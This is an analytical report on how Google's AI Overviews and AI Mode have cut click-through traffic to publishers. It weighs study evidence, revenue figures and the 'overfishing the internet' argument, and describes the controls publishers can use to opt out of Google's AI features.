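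People who write online for a living were more frightened. "It just might be over. Like my whole industry," wrote Paul Tassi, a Forbes contributor, and Moneywise found the same feeling across X, LinkedIn and Bluesky. In *Google Unveils AI-Driven Search Changes That Threaten the Future of Digital Journalism*, Insider Gaming worried most about young sites still trying to make a name for themselves. SFGATE columnist Drew Magary predicted the change would "decimate the journalism industry", according to FeedBagel's *Google's AI search overhaul threatens journalism and internet quality, critic warns*. He also disliked the old system because it made writers change their headlines and even their ideas to suit Google's rankings.

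### How a lost click becomes lost income

When visits fall, a site's advertising income falls with them, but the pages cost as much to write as before.

The best-known estimate of the missing visits comes from the Pew study that Moneywise cited in May. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages That Produce an AI* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pew recorded the browsing of 900 American adults throughout March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of the results pages with an overview, compared with 15% of those without. They clicked a source cited inside the overview on only about 1% of the pages that had one. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of pages with an overview and 16% of pages without.

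Suppose people make 1,000,000 searches that a group of websites could answer. Without an AI summary, 15% of the searches lead to a click, so the sites get 150,000 visits. With a summary, 8% do, and they get 80,000. Assuming 1,000 visits bring in $20, the sites' income falls from $3,000 to $1,600. If the pages cost $2,000 to write and keep up to date, a $1,000 profit becomes a $400 loss, and the owners have to find the money elsewhere, cut someone's hours or stop writing pages like these.

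This example treats Pew's correlation as causal, but Chapekis and colleagues say their data can't establish cause. AI Overviews appeared more often for long searches and for questions. Someone who types a question may want only a short answer, and might not have clicked anything under the old layout either. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the length and wording of searches and for differences between people, but they couldn't adjust for what each person hoped to find. They also fetched the results pages on 10 and 11 April, so some people may have seen a different page when they searched in March. Google dismissed the study, saying it had "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset".

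### What happened when researchers hid AI Overviews

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) isolated the effect of the summaries by choosing at random who would see them. They recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and had each of them use a Chrome extension for two weeks between 7 January and 10 February 2026. For one group, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the remaining results up to fill the gap. Another group saw Google as usual. More than 95% of the people in these two groups later said they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

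The researchers then compared searches that showed an overview in the ordinary group with searches in the other group that would have shown one if the extension had not hidden it. According to PPC Land, which cited a 17 June revision of the paper, people made 0.62 clicks to outside websites per search when the extension hid the overview and 0.37 when Google showed it, a fall of 39.8%. The share of searches without any such click rose from 54% to 73%. When Google had no overview to show, the two groups clicked about equally often, as one would expect if the overviews caused the difference.

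This is the publishers' best evidence. It replaces the shaky step in the worked example with a measured effect, which lowers the share of visits lost only slightly, from 47% to 40%.

But the 40% drop applies only to searches with an overview, which made up about two in five. Across all searches, Agarwal and Sen's April draft reports 0.64 clicks to outside websites per search with overviews hidden and 0.52 with them shown, a drop of about 19%. That is about half the headline figure, but still a heavy loss for a business with thin margins.

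Nearly all the loss came from overviews at the very top of the page, where Google put more than four in five of them. The sites that ranked first lost the most. People looking for information clicked much less. The researchers found no clear effect on searches for a particular website or for something to buy, but they had fewer of those to study.

The researchers sent a third group to AI Mode for every search. This group made 0.36 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.53 in the ordinary group, even though a whole conversation counted as one search. This result matters more now that AI Overviews lead into AI Mode, but it is the least reliable part of the experiment. Many people dropped out or installed tools to bypass AI Mode, and those who stayed had to use it even when they only wanted to reach a site they already knew.

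The experiment left out phones, where a summary can fill the whole screen. It also included fewer people than the roughly 1,500 planned in its registration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026). Neither limitation gives much reason to doubt that overviews reduce clicks, but the exact percentage could differ for the general public.

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) also concluded that AI Overviews reduced Wikipedia's traffic. It compared English Wikipedia articles with the matching articles in other languages, which were presumably unaffected when the overviews first reached the United States. This method is weaker than a randomised experiment because something else may have affected the English articles at the same time.

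Some figures from the search industry are much larger. Ahrefs, a search software company, estimated that overviews cut clicks to top-ranking pages by 34.5% in April 2025 and 58% by February 2026, according to PPC Land. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, found that where Google showed an overview, clicks per search on its 42 clients' results fell by 61% between June 2024 and September 2025. Seer also recorded a 68% fall for paid advertisements on these searches. Agarwal and Sen found no effect on advertisements, so Seer's numbers probably include changes that the overviews didn't cause.

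The most alarming figure came from DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail. It told Britain's competition regulator that its click-through rates had fallen by 89% in the worst case in 2025 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*).

### Publishers' traffic before and after May

Much of the evidence in the May coverage was old. Pew's browsing data was more than a year old. In Time, Schneid used a warning from Lily Ray that dated from 2025, so Ray could not have been reacting to the new search box. The quarrel also predated the redesign. In September 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the publishing executive Neil Vogel had called Google a "bad actor", while Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, had contrasted its answers with the days when it had been a "great patron" of the web. These views and figures still have some value as evidence,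 but they describe the situation before the redesign, which may have made it worse.

Chartbeat, whose software counts readers for publishers, has figures from before and after the launch. The University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* reported the best-known figure, a one-third fall in search traffic in 2025. *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) and *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reported newer figures in October 2026.

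| What Chartbeat counted | Period | Result | Before or after the redesign | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits from Google Search to over 2,500 news sites | November 2024 to November 2025 | Down 33% | Before | University of Oxford |
| Page views from Google Search worldwide | December 2024 to December 2025 | Down 34% | Before | Axios |
| Visits from Google Search to hundreds of publishers | July 2025 to July 2026 | Down 40% | Ten months before, two after | Abu-Fadel |
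| Search engines' share of page views in North America | Third quarter of 2026 | 12% | After | Southern |

The 40% fall was twice as steep as the one the year before, but Chartbeat had already measured a fall of a third by November 2025. If its groups of sites are comparable, the decline had sped up at least six months before Google announced the redesign, so the redesign can't explain the whole difference.

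The choice of starting month matters too. November 2024 was the month of an American presidential election, when people read more news than usual. Tobitt (2026), in *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025*, also reported a fall of only 21% since May 2023. If the figures cover the same sites, search traffic must have risen by about 18% between May 2023 and the election and then fallen. The election can't be the whole explanation, because the fall measured from December was just as large.

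Other estimates from before the redesign were milder. Digital Content Next, a trade body for American publishers, surveyed 19 of its members and found a median year-over-year fall of 10% in visits from Google Search over eight weeks in May and June 2025. The sample was small and consisted of established, well-known companies. Matthew Monahan, who runs a publishing software business at The Washington Post, said visits from search had fallen 10 to 15% worldwide, according to Nieman Lab. He was more worried that fewer young people were coming directly to news sites, which Google's layout doesn't explain.

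Individual companies have reported falls in Google traffic since May. *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%* (Southern, 2026) covers a November announcement by the company, a large American publisher whose Google traffic had fallen before. In July the Association of Online Publishers, a British trade body, released a study of eight leading publishers. *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve* (Reeves, 2026) uses the study to forecast that their Google traffic will halve by the third quarter of 2027. The forecast assumes that present trends will continue, and it comes from an organisation that campaigns for publishers.

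Southern warned that the 12% share in Chartbeat's newest figures doesn't by itself prove that search sent fewer readers, because the share also falls when other traffic grows. In *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers*, Southern (2026) reported increases in direct visits, in clicks from one page of a site to another, and in "dark social", which means visits from places the software can't identify, such as private messages.

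France got Google's AI search two months late, so French sites' Google traffic in May and June could serve as a baseline for measuring how AI search affected similar publishers elsewhere. This would be a better test than comparing July 2025 with July 2026, though it would still measure only the combined effect of Google's AI features.

### Searches that end without a click

Another popular measure of the damage is the share of zero-click searches. As many as 68% of American Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click through to a public website, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. The research firm SparkToro calculated the figure from Similarweb traffic data collected before the redesign.

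AI is responsible for only part of the 68%. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, half of all searches ended without an outside click even when the extension hid the overviews. People check the weather, notice a typing mistake and search again, or see what they need in the line of text under a link. With overviews showing, the figure rose to 60%, so the overviews turned about one search in ten into a zero-click search.

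### How much of the fall did Google's AI cause?

The experiment's results are hard to reconcile with Chartbeat's figures. AI Overviews were already established in the United States by 2025, so their existence alone can't explain a further fall of a third. They did become more common. Pew's panel saw them on about 18% of searches in March 2025, and Agarwal and Sen's participants saw them on about 42% in early 2026. The two groups differ, but if the increase was roughly that large, the experiment's results imply that it would have reduced websites' clicks by about 9%. Chartbeat recorded a fall more than three times as large over a roughly similar period.

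Part of the gap could still be Google's doing. AI Mode was growing quickly, and the effect of overviews may be stronger on phones. Google also changes its rankings several times a year, and it released one of these "core updates" in May 2026, the month of the redesign (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026). Because a core update can reduce traffic to some sites and increase it to others, it can explain a collapse at a single publisher better than an average fall across thousands, unless Google was moving readers from news sites as a group to sites such as Reddit and YouTube.

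Chatbots are another likely cause. UCLA Anderson Review described research in which people who started using chatbots made fewer web searches. In May 2025, Apple executive Eddy Cue testified that searches in Apple's Safari browser had recently fallen for the first time in 22 years. The Columbia Journalism Review linked the drop to AI search tools. If someone asks ChatGPT about frozen rice instead of searching Google, Google can't send that person to a publisher, whatever its results page looks like.

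The loss of traffic from Facebook and X hurt publishers badly and helps explain why they are poor. It doesn't explain why Google sends them fewer readers, because it doesn't reduce the number of people who click on Google results.

Google maintains that the total number of clicks it sends to websites is stable and that their quality has improved. PPC Land reported that Elizabeth Reid had called visits from AI Overviews "higher-quality clicks", arguing that these visitors stayed longer and were more likely to buy something. Another Google vice president, Nick Fox, said in May 2025 that "from our point of view the web is thriving".

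The claim about stable totals could be true and still leave publishers worse off. By the experiment's figures, people would have to search about 23% more to offset the clicks that overviews remove. Searches have been growing, but Agarwal and Sen found that people who saw overviews searched no more often than people who didn't. The growth probably had other causes, then, and would have sent websites even more visitors without overviews. A stable total can also hide a large shift in traffic between sites. Google's executives have themselves said that they look at traffic in the aggregate and that it now goes to a wider range of sources.

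The evidence on quality goes against Google. Agarwal and Sen measured how often people went straight back to the results, how often they left a site within ten seconds, and how long they stayed, and found no meaningful differences between the two groups. If overviews had removed mainly worthless visits, the remaining visits should have looked better. The researchers didn't measure purchases, so Google could still be right about shoppers, but it would need to publish data to show it.

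### Layoffs and sales

Business Insider is the usual example of jobs lost to AI search. It cut about 21% of its staff in May 2025, and its chief executive, Barbara Peng, said the company had to "endure extreme traffic drops outside of our control". Its visits from search had fallen by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Claremont McKenna College. AI Overviews launched in May 2024, about two years into that period, so they can't have started the decline, though they may well have made it worse.

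The same report said that search traffic had fallen by just over half at HuffPost in three years and by nearly as much at The Washington Post. Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025) reported that total visits to CNN's website had dropped by about 30% in a year, though it noted that many factors affect such numbers.

Vox Media blamed the "decimation of search traffic" when it began selling parts of its business in May 2026, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Digiday reported in the week of Google's announcement that James Murdoch was buying about half of the company for around $300 million. A deal of that size takes more than a few days to negotiate, so the redesign can't have caused it. The same issue of Digiday also reported that Amazon had halved the commission it pays some publishers for sending it customers, which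 would reduce their income even if all their readers came back.

### Which publishers are most exposed?

The most exposed sites are those that answer questions a few sentences can settle. Press Gazette examined 15 publishers and found that search visits to their explainers, how-to guides and product reviews had fallen by 40% since November 2024, compared with 19% for visits to their homepages. Someone who searches for "how to descale a kettle" has less reason to visit a particular site than someone who searches for a newspaper by name. Axios listed review sites and affiliate marketers, who earn a commission when readers buy something, among the businesses built around the old search. Digiday reported that AI Overviews displaced links to the health sections of major news brands 72% of the time in the first three months of 2026.

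Breaking news has been safer because Google shows fewer overviews for it. Newspapers' recipes, explainers and product guides don't have the same protection. They bring in readers over many months at little cost, and some of the revenue from them pays for reporters.

The losses also vary with a publisher's size. Briefly's *Google's AI Referalls Tank, Sending Far Less Traffic to Online Publishers* cited Chartbeat data showing that search traffic fell by about 60% at small publishers, 47% at medium-sized ones and 22% at large ones. Kalau (2026), in *A 2026 study of search behavior found that 68 percent of Google*, pointed out that the 60% fall took two years, so it shouldn't be compared directly with the 33% annual figure. Kalau added that the same percentage loss hurts a small site more, because a large outlet also has an app, subscribers and a well-known name, while a specialist blog run by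 two people may depend on Google alone for readers.

Large publishers with paying readers are affected too. Jon Slade, the chief executive of the Financial Times, described a "pretty sudden and sustained" decline in traffic from search, according to Gizmodo. But the newspaper still has subscription income when it loses casual visitors, while a site that relies on advertising loses income with every lost visit.

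A few sites may even gain. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan discuss a separate finding that AI Overviews increased activity on Reddit, possibly because Google cites it so often. Most publishers can't expect much traffic from citations. In a later article about their experiment, Agarwal and Sen reported that links inside the overviews produced only about 8% of all clicks.

### Would "Google Zero" be the end?

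Nilay Patel, the editor of the technology site The Verge, coined "Google Zero" for the moment when Google stops sending traffic to outside websites. Publishers at an event in New York disagreed about whether it would come, but all thought they should prepare, Press Gazette reported. In a survey for the Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford, 280 media leaders in 51 countries expected visits from search engines to fall by 43% over three years, well short of Google Zero.

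Many news publishers could survive losing all their search traffic. If search provides 12% of page views in North America, an average publisher there would directly lose about one page view in eight. The total loss would be larger, because someone who arrives from Google may open more articles or eventually subscribe. But publishers have already lost a large part of this traffic. Axios reported that average weekly page views across Chartbeat's publishers fell by only 6% between 2024 and 2025, even though traffic from Google Search dropped by about a third. Axios considered the 6% fall normal for a year without a big election.

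"Final" is therefore too strong for a newspaper with subscribers and an app. A how-to site that gets most of its readers from Google may have suffered the worst of the damage before May 2026. Joshua Jaffe, who leads growth at the publisher 70 Faces Media, told Digiday that sites still getting visits from search could "still win on traffic", but that a publisher already crushed would find it "very hard to climb back".

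"Final" also wrongly suggests that Google has finished. Most of the follow-up questions, and nearly all of the free agents, came too late to be reflected in the traffic figures publishers have released so far. Digiday called the redesign "yet another nail in the coffin", which fits the evidence better.

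## Could AI answers "overfish the internet"?

AI answers could reduce the supply of new web pages by cutting the income that pays for them. They are unlikely to empty the web, because many people publish without depending on visitors from Google, and Google needs new pages to draw on.

In the week of Google's announcement, technology journalist Josh Centers made a darker forecast in Blaze Media's *Google's AI overhaul of Search will overfish the internet to extinction* (2026). He called Google's AI a "factory trawler" that would keep scooping up other people's work even if the fishery collapsed.

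### From fewer readers to fewer pages

Centers thought the old bargain between Google and websites had worked well, because publishers used some of the income from their visitors to create new pages, which improved search results.

In his account, Google's AI breaks this cycle. It takes in billions of pages by journalists, doctors, cooks and hobbyists and paraphrases them in its own answers, so fewer people visit the originals. The sites lose income and stop publishing, which leaves the AI with "nothing fresh to train on". The AI would then, he argued, mostly repeat a shrinking stock of old information.

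The loss of readers is well established, since it appeared in the experiment that hid AI Overviews from some people. It is less certain that sites then stop publishing. Most of the figures Centers gave measured visits and predated the redesign. His one example of a closure was The Planet D, a travel blog that shut down after losing 90% of its traffic. He also blamed a September 2023 change to Google's rankings for ruining recipe blogs, how-to sites and product reviewers. AI Overviews launched eight months later, so AI answers can't explain all the damage he described.

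### What overfishing is

Suppose ten boats fish the same lake. The fish they leave in the water breed and supply next year's catch. A crew that takes an extra tonne today keeps all the money from it, but all ten boats share the damage to next year's catch. Each crew therefore has a reason to keep fishing, even when they would all earn more if they all fished less. In 1954, the economist H. Scott Gordon described how, where anyone may fish, boats keep arriving until fishing no longer makes a profit.

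AI answers can deplete the income that would have paid for new web pages. They don't use up existing pages the way fishing boats use up fish, because any number of people and AI systems can read the same page about freezing rice.

The comparison holds in one respect, because whoever takes the fish or the information doesn't bear all of the resulting loss. When an AI agent reads a page for someone, the user benefits but the publisher gets "no impression, no click, no pageview", according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026). Charging for this use would be difficult because an answer may combine several sources, and there is no standard way to record how much each one contributed.

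Centers also accused Google of "enclosure", a term from English history for landowners fencing off common land that villagers had used for grazing. In his version, a company builds something everyone depends on, charges for it, and finally replaces the people who used to produce things there. The financial analyst Richard Kramer made a similar complaint, telling The New York Times that Google was "reducing everyone to raw data providers", according to TechRepublic's *Google Gives Search Its Biggest AI Overhaul in 25 Years* (2026).

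It is odd to accuse Google of both enclosing the web and overfishing it, because overfishing happens where nobody controls the water. Someone who owned a whole lake would have a good reason to leave enough fish, because emptying it would lose them next year's income. If Google really had enclosed the web, it would be less likely to exhaust it.

Google's position is somewhere in between. It doesn't own other people's pages, and rival AI companies can read them too, but it handles most searches and so controls much of the audience. Like the biggest of several boats on a lake, it would suffer badly if the fish ran out, but it can't be sure that OpenAI wouldn't take whatever it left.

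This complicates Centers's remedy of action against Google's monopoly. If several equal rivals replaced Google, each would bear less of the harm it did to the web, and so would have less reason to hold back. But rivals might also compete for good sources by offering publishers better terms, which a monopolist has little need to do.

Unlike fish, publishers can also change their behavior in response. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (2026) cites a model by Keinan and Ben-Porat in which creators choose what to make and whether to share it with AI platforms. Some publishers may rewrite their pages so that AI answers credit them more often. A publisher that puts its work behind a paywall may stay in business, but people who don't pay can no longer read it. The open web could shrink considerably this way even if few sites close.

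### Which answers would suffer first?

Centers worried about training, but Google's answers also depend on pages the system looks up when someone asks a question. A shortage of new pages would affect these lookups much sooner than it would affect training.

If every recipe site closed tomorrow, language models could still explain how to freeze rice, because they learned from copies that their makers had already collected. A shortage of new writing would appear gradually as companies trained new models, and they could make up some of it by paying people to write.

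Answers that depend on looking things up have no such reserve. If a town's only newspaper closes on Friday, Google's system may find no report of Monday's council meeting, however good its language model is. The same goes for a new phone nobody has tested or a tax rule nobody has explained. Answers about recent events, new products and local affairs would therefore get worse first, while advice about rice might stay sound for decades.

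Overfishing might not make the web look emptier, because AI has made pages very cheap to produce. *Towards an Agent-First Web* warns that AI-written material could displace the work of journalists and researchers. An answer engine might then find twenty pages about the new phone that all paraphrase the manufacturer's announcement. Checking whether Centers is right would require counting the people who had tested the phone, which is much harder than counting pages.

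### A hundred invented websites

A small example shows how lost income can reduce the number of sites. All its numbers are invented except the 47%, the gap in clicks Pew found between searches with and without an AI Overview.

In a hypothetical group of 100 websites, each site earns $60,000 a year from visitors who come through Google. The cheapest costs $1,000 a year to run, the next $2,000, and so on up to $100,000. A site closes if it costs more than it earns, so 60 survive.

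Suppose AI answers take away 47% of visits and income falls by the same share. Each site then earns $31,800, so only the 31 cheapest to run can stay open. The number of closures depends on how running costs vary between sites. If most of the 60 sites cost just under $60,000 to run, nearly all would close.

A 47% loss is a severe assumption, because not every search has an overview. The 19% loss that Agarwal and Sen found across all searches would leave each site with $48,600, and 48 of the 60 sites would stay open.

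Real sites also have ways to survive that the example leaves out. The table applies the 47% loss of visits again, with one change at a time.

| Change to the example | Sites open before | Sites open after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 31 |
| Subscribers provide half of each site's income | 60 | 45 |
| Volunteers run every fifth site and pay its costs | 68 | 45 |
| Readers of closed sites move to the remaining sites | 60 | 43 |

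With subscriptions, $30,000 of each site's income is safe and the other $30,000 falls to $15,900, for a total of $45,900. Talking Points Memo, an American political site that sells memberships, is a real example. Its founder, Josh Marshall, wrote in July 2026 that Google's change was a catastrophe for publishers but not for his own site, because "we were never very reliant on search" (Talking Points Memo's *The End of Search*). The table slightly overstates how much subscriptions protect a site, since some subscribers first find it through Google.

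The volunteer-run sites stay open whatever happens to advertising, including some that would be too expensive to run as businesses. This assumes that volunteers will keep writing for a smaller audience, and they may not.

When readers move between sites, each closure raises the income of the sites that remain. The combined income of the 60 sites falls from $3.6 million to about $1.9 million, but fewer sites share it. Once 43 remain, each earns about $44,400, which covers the $43,000 that the most expensive one needs. This works for recipe blogs, since a reader who loses one can easily find another, but readers who lose their town's only newspaper may have nowhere similar to go.

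Income may also fall less than visits if advertisers pay more to reach the remaining readers. The second-quarter filing from Google's parent company, Alphabet (2026), gives some evidence of this. Google showed 12% fewer ads on its partners' sites and apps than a year earlier, but the price per ad shown rose 13%, so its revenue from them hardly changed. Websites did worse than this total suggests, because revenue fell at AdSense, which places ads on websites, and rose at AdMob, which serves apps.

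In every version of the example, the sites that cost the most to run close first, unless volunteers cover their costs. Good reporting and careful product tests cost far more than rewriting someone else's, so a loss that hit every site equally would harm original work most.

### Would original work find readers?

Google expects the losses to be uneven, as Reid implied in November when she contrasted shallow reporting with in-depth research. Search Engine Journal's *Google I/O Didn't End SEO. The Risk Is Somewhere Else* (2026) similarly predicted that original analysis and data would keep attracting visits. Google's guidance for website owners recommends "non-commodity" content, meaning work that isn't interchangeable with what other sites offer.

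Suppose that, of the 60 sites open at the start in the example, the 30 cheapest to run publish generic answers and lose 84% of their income, while the 30 most expensive do original work and lose 10%. The average loss is still 47%, and 33 sites survive, about as many as when every site lost the same share. But 24 of the survivors now do original work, compared with one in the earlier case. If Reid is right, the web could lose nearly half its sites but keep most of those that do original work.

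Search Engine Journal argued that unique information would still bring visits because Google has to show where it came from. But few people click the links inside AI Overviews, and an AI answer can give the main finding of a newspaper's months-long investigation in two sentences.

A site's protection depends more on how much a reader loses by getting only the summary than on how original its work is. Fashion blogs, Reid's own example, do well on this test because readers enjoy the writer's company and opinions. A consumer group that tests forty kettles does badly because most people only want to know which one to buy. Travel blogs probably fall in the middle, and The Planet D's closure suggests that first-hand experience alone doesn't guarantee protection.

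Economists have begun to model how publishers might respond. In *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization*, a theoretical paper from October 2026, the response depends on how reliable the AI is. If it is moderately reliable, publishers can keep their readers by charging less. Readers gain, publishers earn less, and the content stays the same. If it is more reliable, lower prices aren't enough to keep every reader, so publishers change what they produce. They put less effort into qualities that all readers value and more into suiting particular tastes. This shift is weaker where many publishers compete, because they already cater to particular tastes.

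This prediction is less comforting than Reid's. Publishers in the model keep their remaining readers by suiting them better, which could mean deeper research or, equally, a stronger political slant.

The paper cites early evidence that AI search mainly removes casual readers and leaves a smaller, more engaged audience, but Agarwal and Sen found no increase in engagement among the visits that remained. The model is still useful for showing that publishers can lose money for some time before readers notice any change in what they publish.

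### Have people stopped contributing?

The strongest evidence that AI answers can reduce the supply of new writing comes from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions for free. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), by Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs, compares Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russian and Chinese and with mathematics forums. Users of the Russian and Chinese sites had less access to ChatGPT, and the early ChatGPT was not much help with mathematics. Within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these other sites.

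The researchers found that experienced users were also posting less, so ChatGPT had not only removed beginners' questions that others had answered many times before. They also found that the quality of posts, judged by readers' votes, had not improved, though it would have if mainly poor posts had disappeared.

Stack Overflow's contributors never received any advertising money, so lost income can't explain why they posted less. A programmer who asks ChatGPT gets an answer in private, which leaves no public page to help the next person or inform a later AI. Volunteers can keep writing without advertising income, but they may have no readers left, so they are less of a safeguard than they seem in the example of the hundred websites.

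Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen reported in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (2024) that Reddit's programming forums showed no comparable decline, and suggested that social ties kept people there. This supports Reid's point about readers who want to belong to a community, though a friendly forum may not produce many reliable answers.

The evidence from Wikipedia is mixed. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025), by Liang Lyu and colleagues, found that among newly created, popular articles, editing fell more on those that resembled what ChatGPT could write. But Neal Reeves and colleagues at King's College London found no overall fall in the number of edits or editors across twelve language editions after ChatGPT's release. People may have shifted their effort between subjects, or the loss may have been too small to show up in the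 totals.

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* estimated that AI Overviews reduced English Wikipedia's visits from search engines by about 100 million a month. Wikipedia sells no advertising, so the loss doesn't directly reduce its income, but its editors and donors come from its readers. The study measured visits, not edits, and described the cycle that Centers feared as a "potential feedback loop".

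This research on contributions all concerns ChatGPT and predates the May 2026 redesign. It shows that an AI that answers questions well can reduce how much people write for one another, at least on some sites. Whether Google's new Search has the same effect probably depends on the kind of site, as the contrast between Stack Overflow and Reddit suggests.

### Does Google capture all the value?

Users get some of the value of AI answers because they receive a quick answer for free, although Centers predicted that Google would "capture all value inside the platform". Whether Google earns what the publishers lose is an open question.

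As evidence, Centers wrote that Google's advertising revenue was once split about evenly between Google and the rest of the web, and that over 90% now went to Google. Alphabet's filing supports the 90% figure. In the second quarter of 2026, ads on partners' sites and apps brought in $7.3 billion of Google's $81.6 billion in advertising revenue, or 9%.

But AI answers can't have caused most of that shift, because the partners' share had already dropped to about 13% in 2023, before AI Overviews existed. Google also doesn't keep all of the 90%, which includes advertising on YouTube, because it pays some of that advertising money to the people who make the videos.

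Google's revenue from Search and related products, including Gmail and Maps, was 19% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. By the third quarter that growth had slowed to 12%, and revenue was barely higher than in the second. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) cites Alphabet's third-quarter filing, which shows that growth in ad clicks slowed to 8%, from 13% the quarter before, while the average price per click rose 4%.

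Google's Philipp Schindler told investors that the slowdown reflected "lower monetization" in AI Mode, according to a Register report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026). Alphabet's main shares fell 12.6% the next day, their worst day since the company went public in 2004 (Rijo, *Is AI Mode doomed?*, 2026).

So Google does not capture all the value, at least in AI Mode. When someone asks AI Mode about kettles, a review site may lose a visit, and Google may also earn less than it would have from an ordinary search. The user saves some time, but no one receives any revenue that the site and Google lose.

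AI Overviews seem to be a better business. PPC Land reported that in July Schindler called Google's income from searches with overviews "encouraging", even as Google added them to more searches by people looking to buy something. That fits Agarwal and Sen's finding that overviews did not affect ad clicks. If both are right, AI Overviews can take visits away from publishers without Google losing much income.

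Some critics have gone too far in concluding that AI is ruining Google. *Google's Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly* (Landymore, 2026) said that fewer people were seeing and clicking on Google's advertisements, but Alphabet's filing shows that clicks rose. Landymore relied on reporting by The New York Times, including an interview with a marketer who had cut a single client's spending on search advertisements from $2,000 a month to $500.

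Landymore also noted that search had fallen below half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time. That happened because Google Cloud, which rents out computing power, grew much faster. Its revenue more than doubled to $30.7 billion, according to Xinhua.

To earn more from AI Mode, Google began showing advertisements there in ten more countries in the week of the third-quarter results. It has also planned advertisements inside AI answers, and these might include a chat program so that customers would not need to open the advertiser's website. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson described these plans in June in Newsday's *Google's AI shift is causing a collective freak-out* (2026). She thought Google was partly dismantling the business that had made it rich, and found analysts divided over whether that was wise. If the new advertisements succeed, Google will come closer to what Centers described,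 because it could earn as much as before while sending far fewer people to other sites.

### Would Google let the web run dry?

Google's best reply to the overfishing charge is that overfishing would hurt Google too. According to Search Engine Journal, Google's guidance for website owners says that its AI features rely on the Search index and on links to supporting pages. Without new pages to draw on, an answer engine would give outdated answers, and people would have less reason to use it.

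That is a good reason to expect Google to act before the web collapses, but it gives any particular publisher little reassurance. Google needs someone to report on a council meeting, but one newspaper is enough for that, even one that earns little.

Timing also discourages Google from showing fewer AI answers. Doing so might lose it users to ChatGPT within months, whereas a decline in new pages could take years to harm its answers and would harm its rivals' answers as well. The ten crews on the lake have the same problem, except that they can at least see their catch getting smaller. In May, Search Engine Journal noted that website owners couldn't use Google's reports to tell which visits came from AI features, and that Google hadn't explained how it would tell them when an information agent had used their work.

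A company that needs new pages can also pay for them. According to *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026), Microsoft announced a marketplace in February 2026 where publishers' payments depend on how much AI services use their work. Google has long done something similar for video. Some of the fees it pays YouTube's video suppliers depend on the revenue their videos bring in, so suppliers earn money even when viewers never leave YouTube.

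## How have Google, regulators and courts responded to publishers?

By December 2026, publishers could keep their pages out of Google's AI answers while staying in its ordinary search results. They could also see how many readers the answers sent them. Google was paying about 100 publishers for their contributions, though some had received less than $1,000 over several months. None of the main legal actions had made Google pay publishers in general or restore their lost traffic.

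The opt-out addresses publishers' complaint that they could not refuse to let Google use their pages in its AI answers. Those answers draw on the pages that Google's main crawler, Googlebot, collects for Search, so a publisher that wanted readers from Search also had to supply the answers that were taking readers away. Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety, sued Google over AI Overviews in September 2025. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) took up the same complaint, and its June 2026 order has changed more for publishers than any court case so far.

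### What could publishers already block?

Google uses web pages to train its AI models, and a particular page is hard to remove from a model after training. Google also looks pages up when someone asks a question, which is called grounding. A publisher may need a different control for each use.

| Control | What it blocks | What it doesn't block | What it costs the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule against Googlebot in robots.txt, a site's file of instructions for crawlers | Google reading the page, for Search or for AI | Use of copies Google already has in its models | Nearly all its visibility in Search |
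| Google-Extended, a separate entry in robots.txt | Training Gemini models, and grounding in the Gemini app and Google's cloud services | Grounding in AI Overviews and AI Mode | Nothing in Search |
| "nosnippet", an instruction in the page's code | Showing the page's text in results, or feeding it directly into AI Overviews and AI Mode | Training Gemini | The description under its link |
| "max-snippet", which sets a maximum length | The same uses, beyond that length | Use of a shorter passage | Part of the description |
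| The Search Console switch, since June 2026 | Links and grounding in AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features of Discover, Google's mobile feed | Grounding in the separate Gemini app | Any visits from those features |

Google-Extended does not cover AI Overviews, which publishers blame for their lost readers. A publisher could reasonably assume that it covers all of Google's AI.

The snippet instructions came closest to a real opt-out because they also apply to AI Overviews, as Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* confirms. A page marked "nosnippet" could stay in the search results, but only as a title and address, possibly below an AI answer written from other people's pages. PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* (2026) therefore slightly overstated the problem when it said publishers had to accept the AI features or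 lose conventional search visibility.

### The opt-out and its price

On 3 June 2026, two weeks after announcing the new search box, Google began testing a switch in Search Console, its free tool for website owners, that lets sites opt out of Search's AI features. Sites that opt out get no links or visits from those features. Google promised in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* not to use the choice as a ranking signal in the rest of Search. The test started with some British website owners, and Google said a global release would follow. Herdl's *Search generative AI controls rolling out beyond the UK* later reported that owners in other countries, including the United States, could see the switch too.

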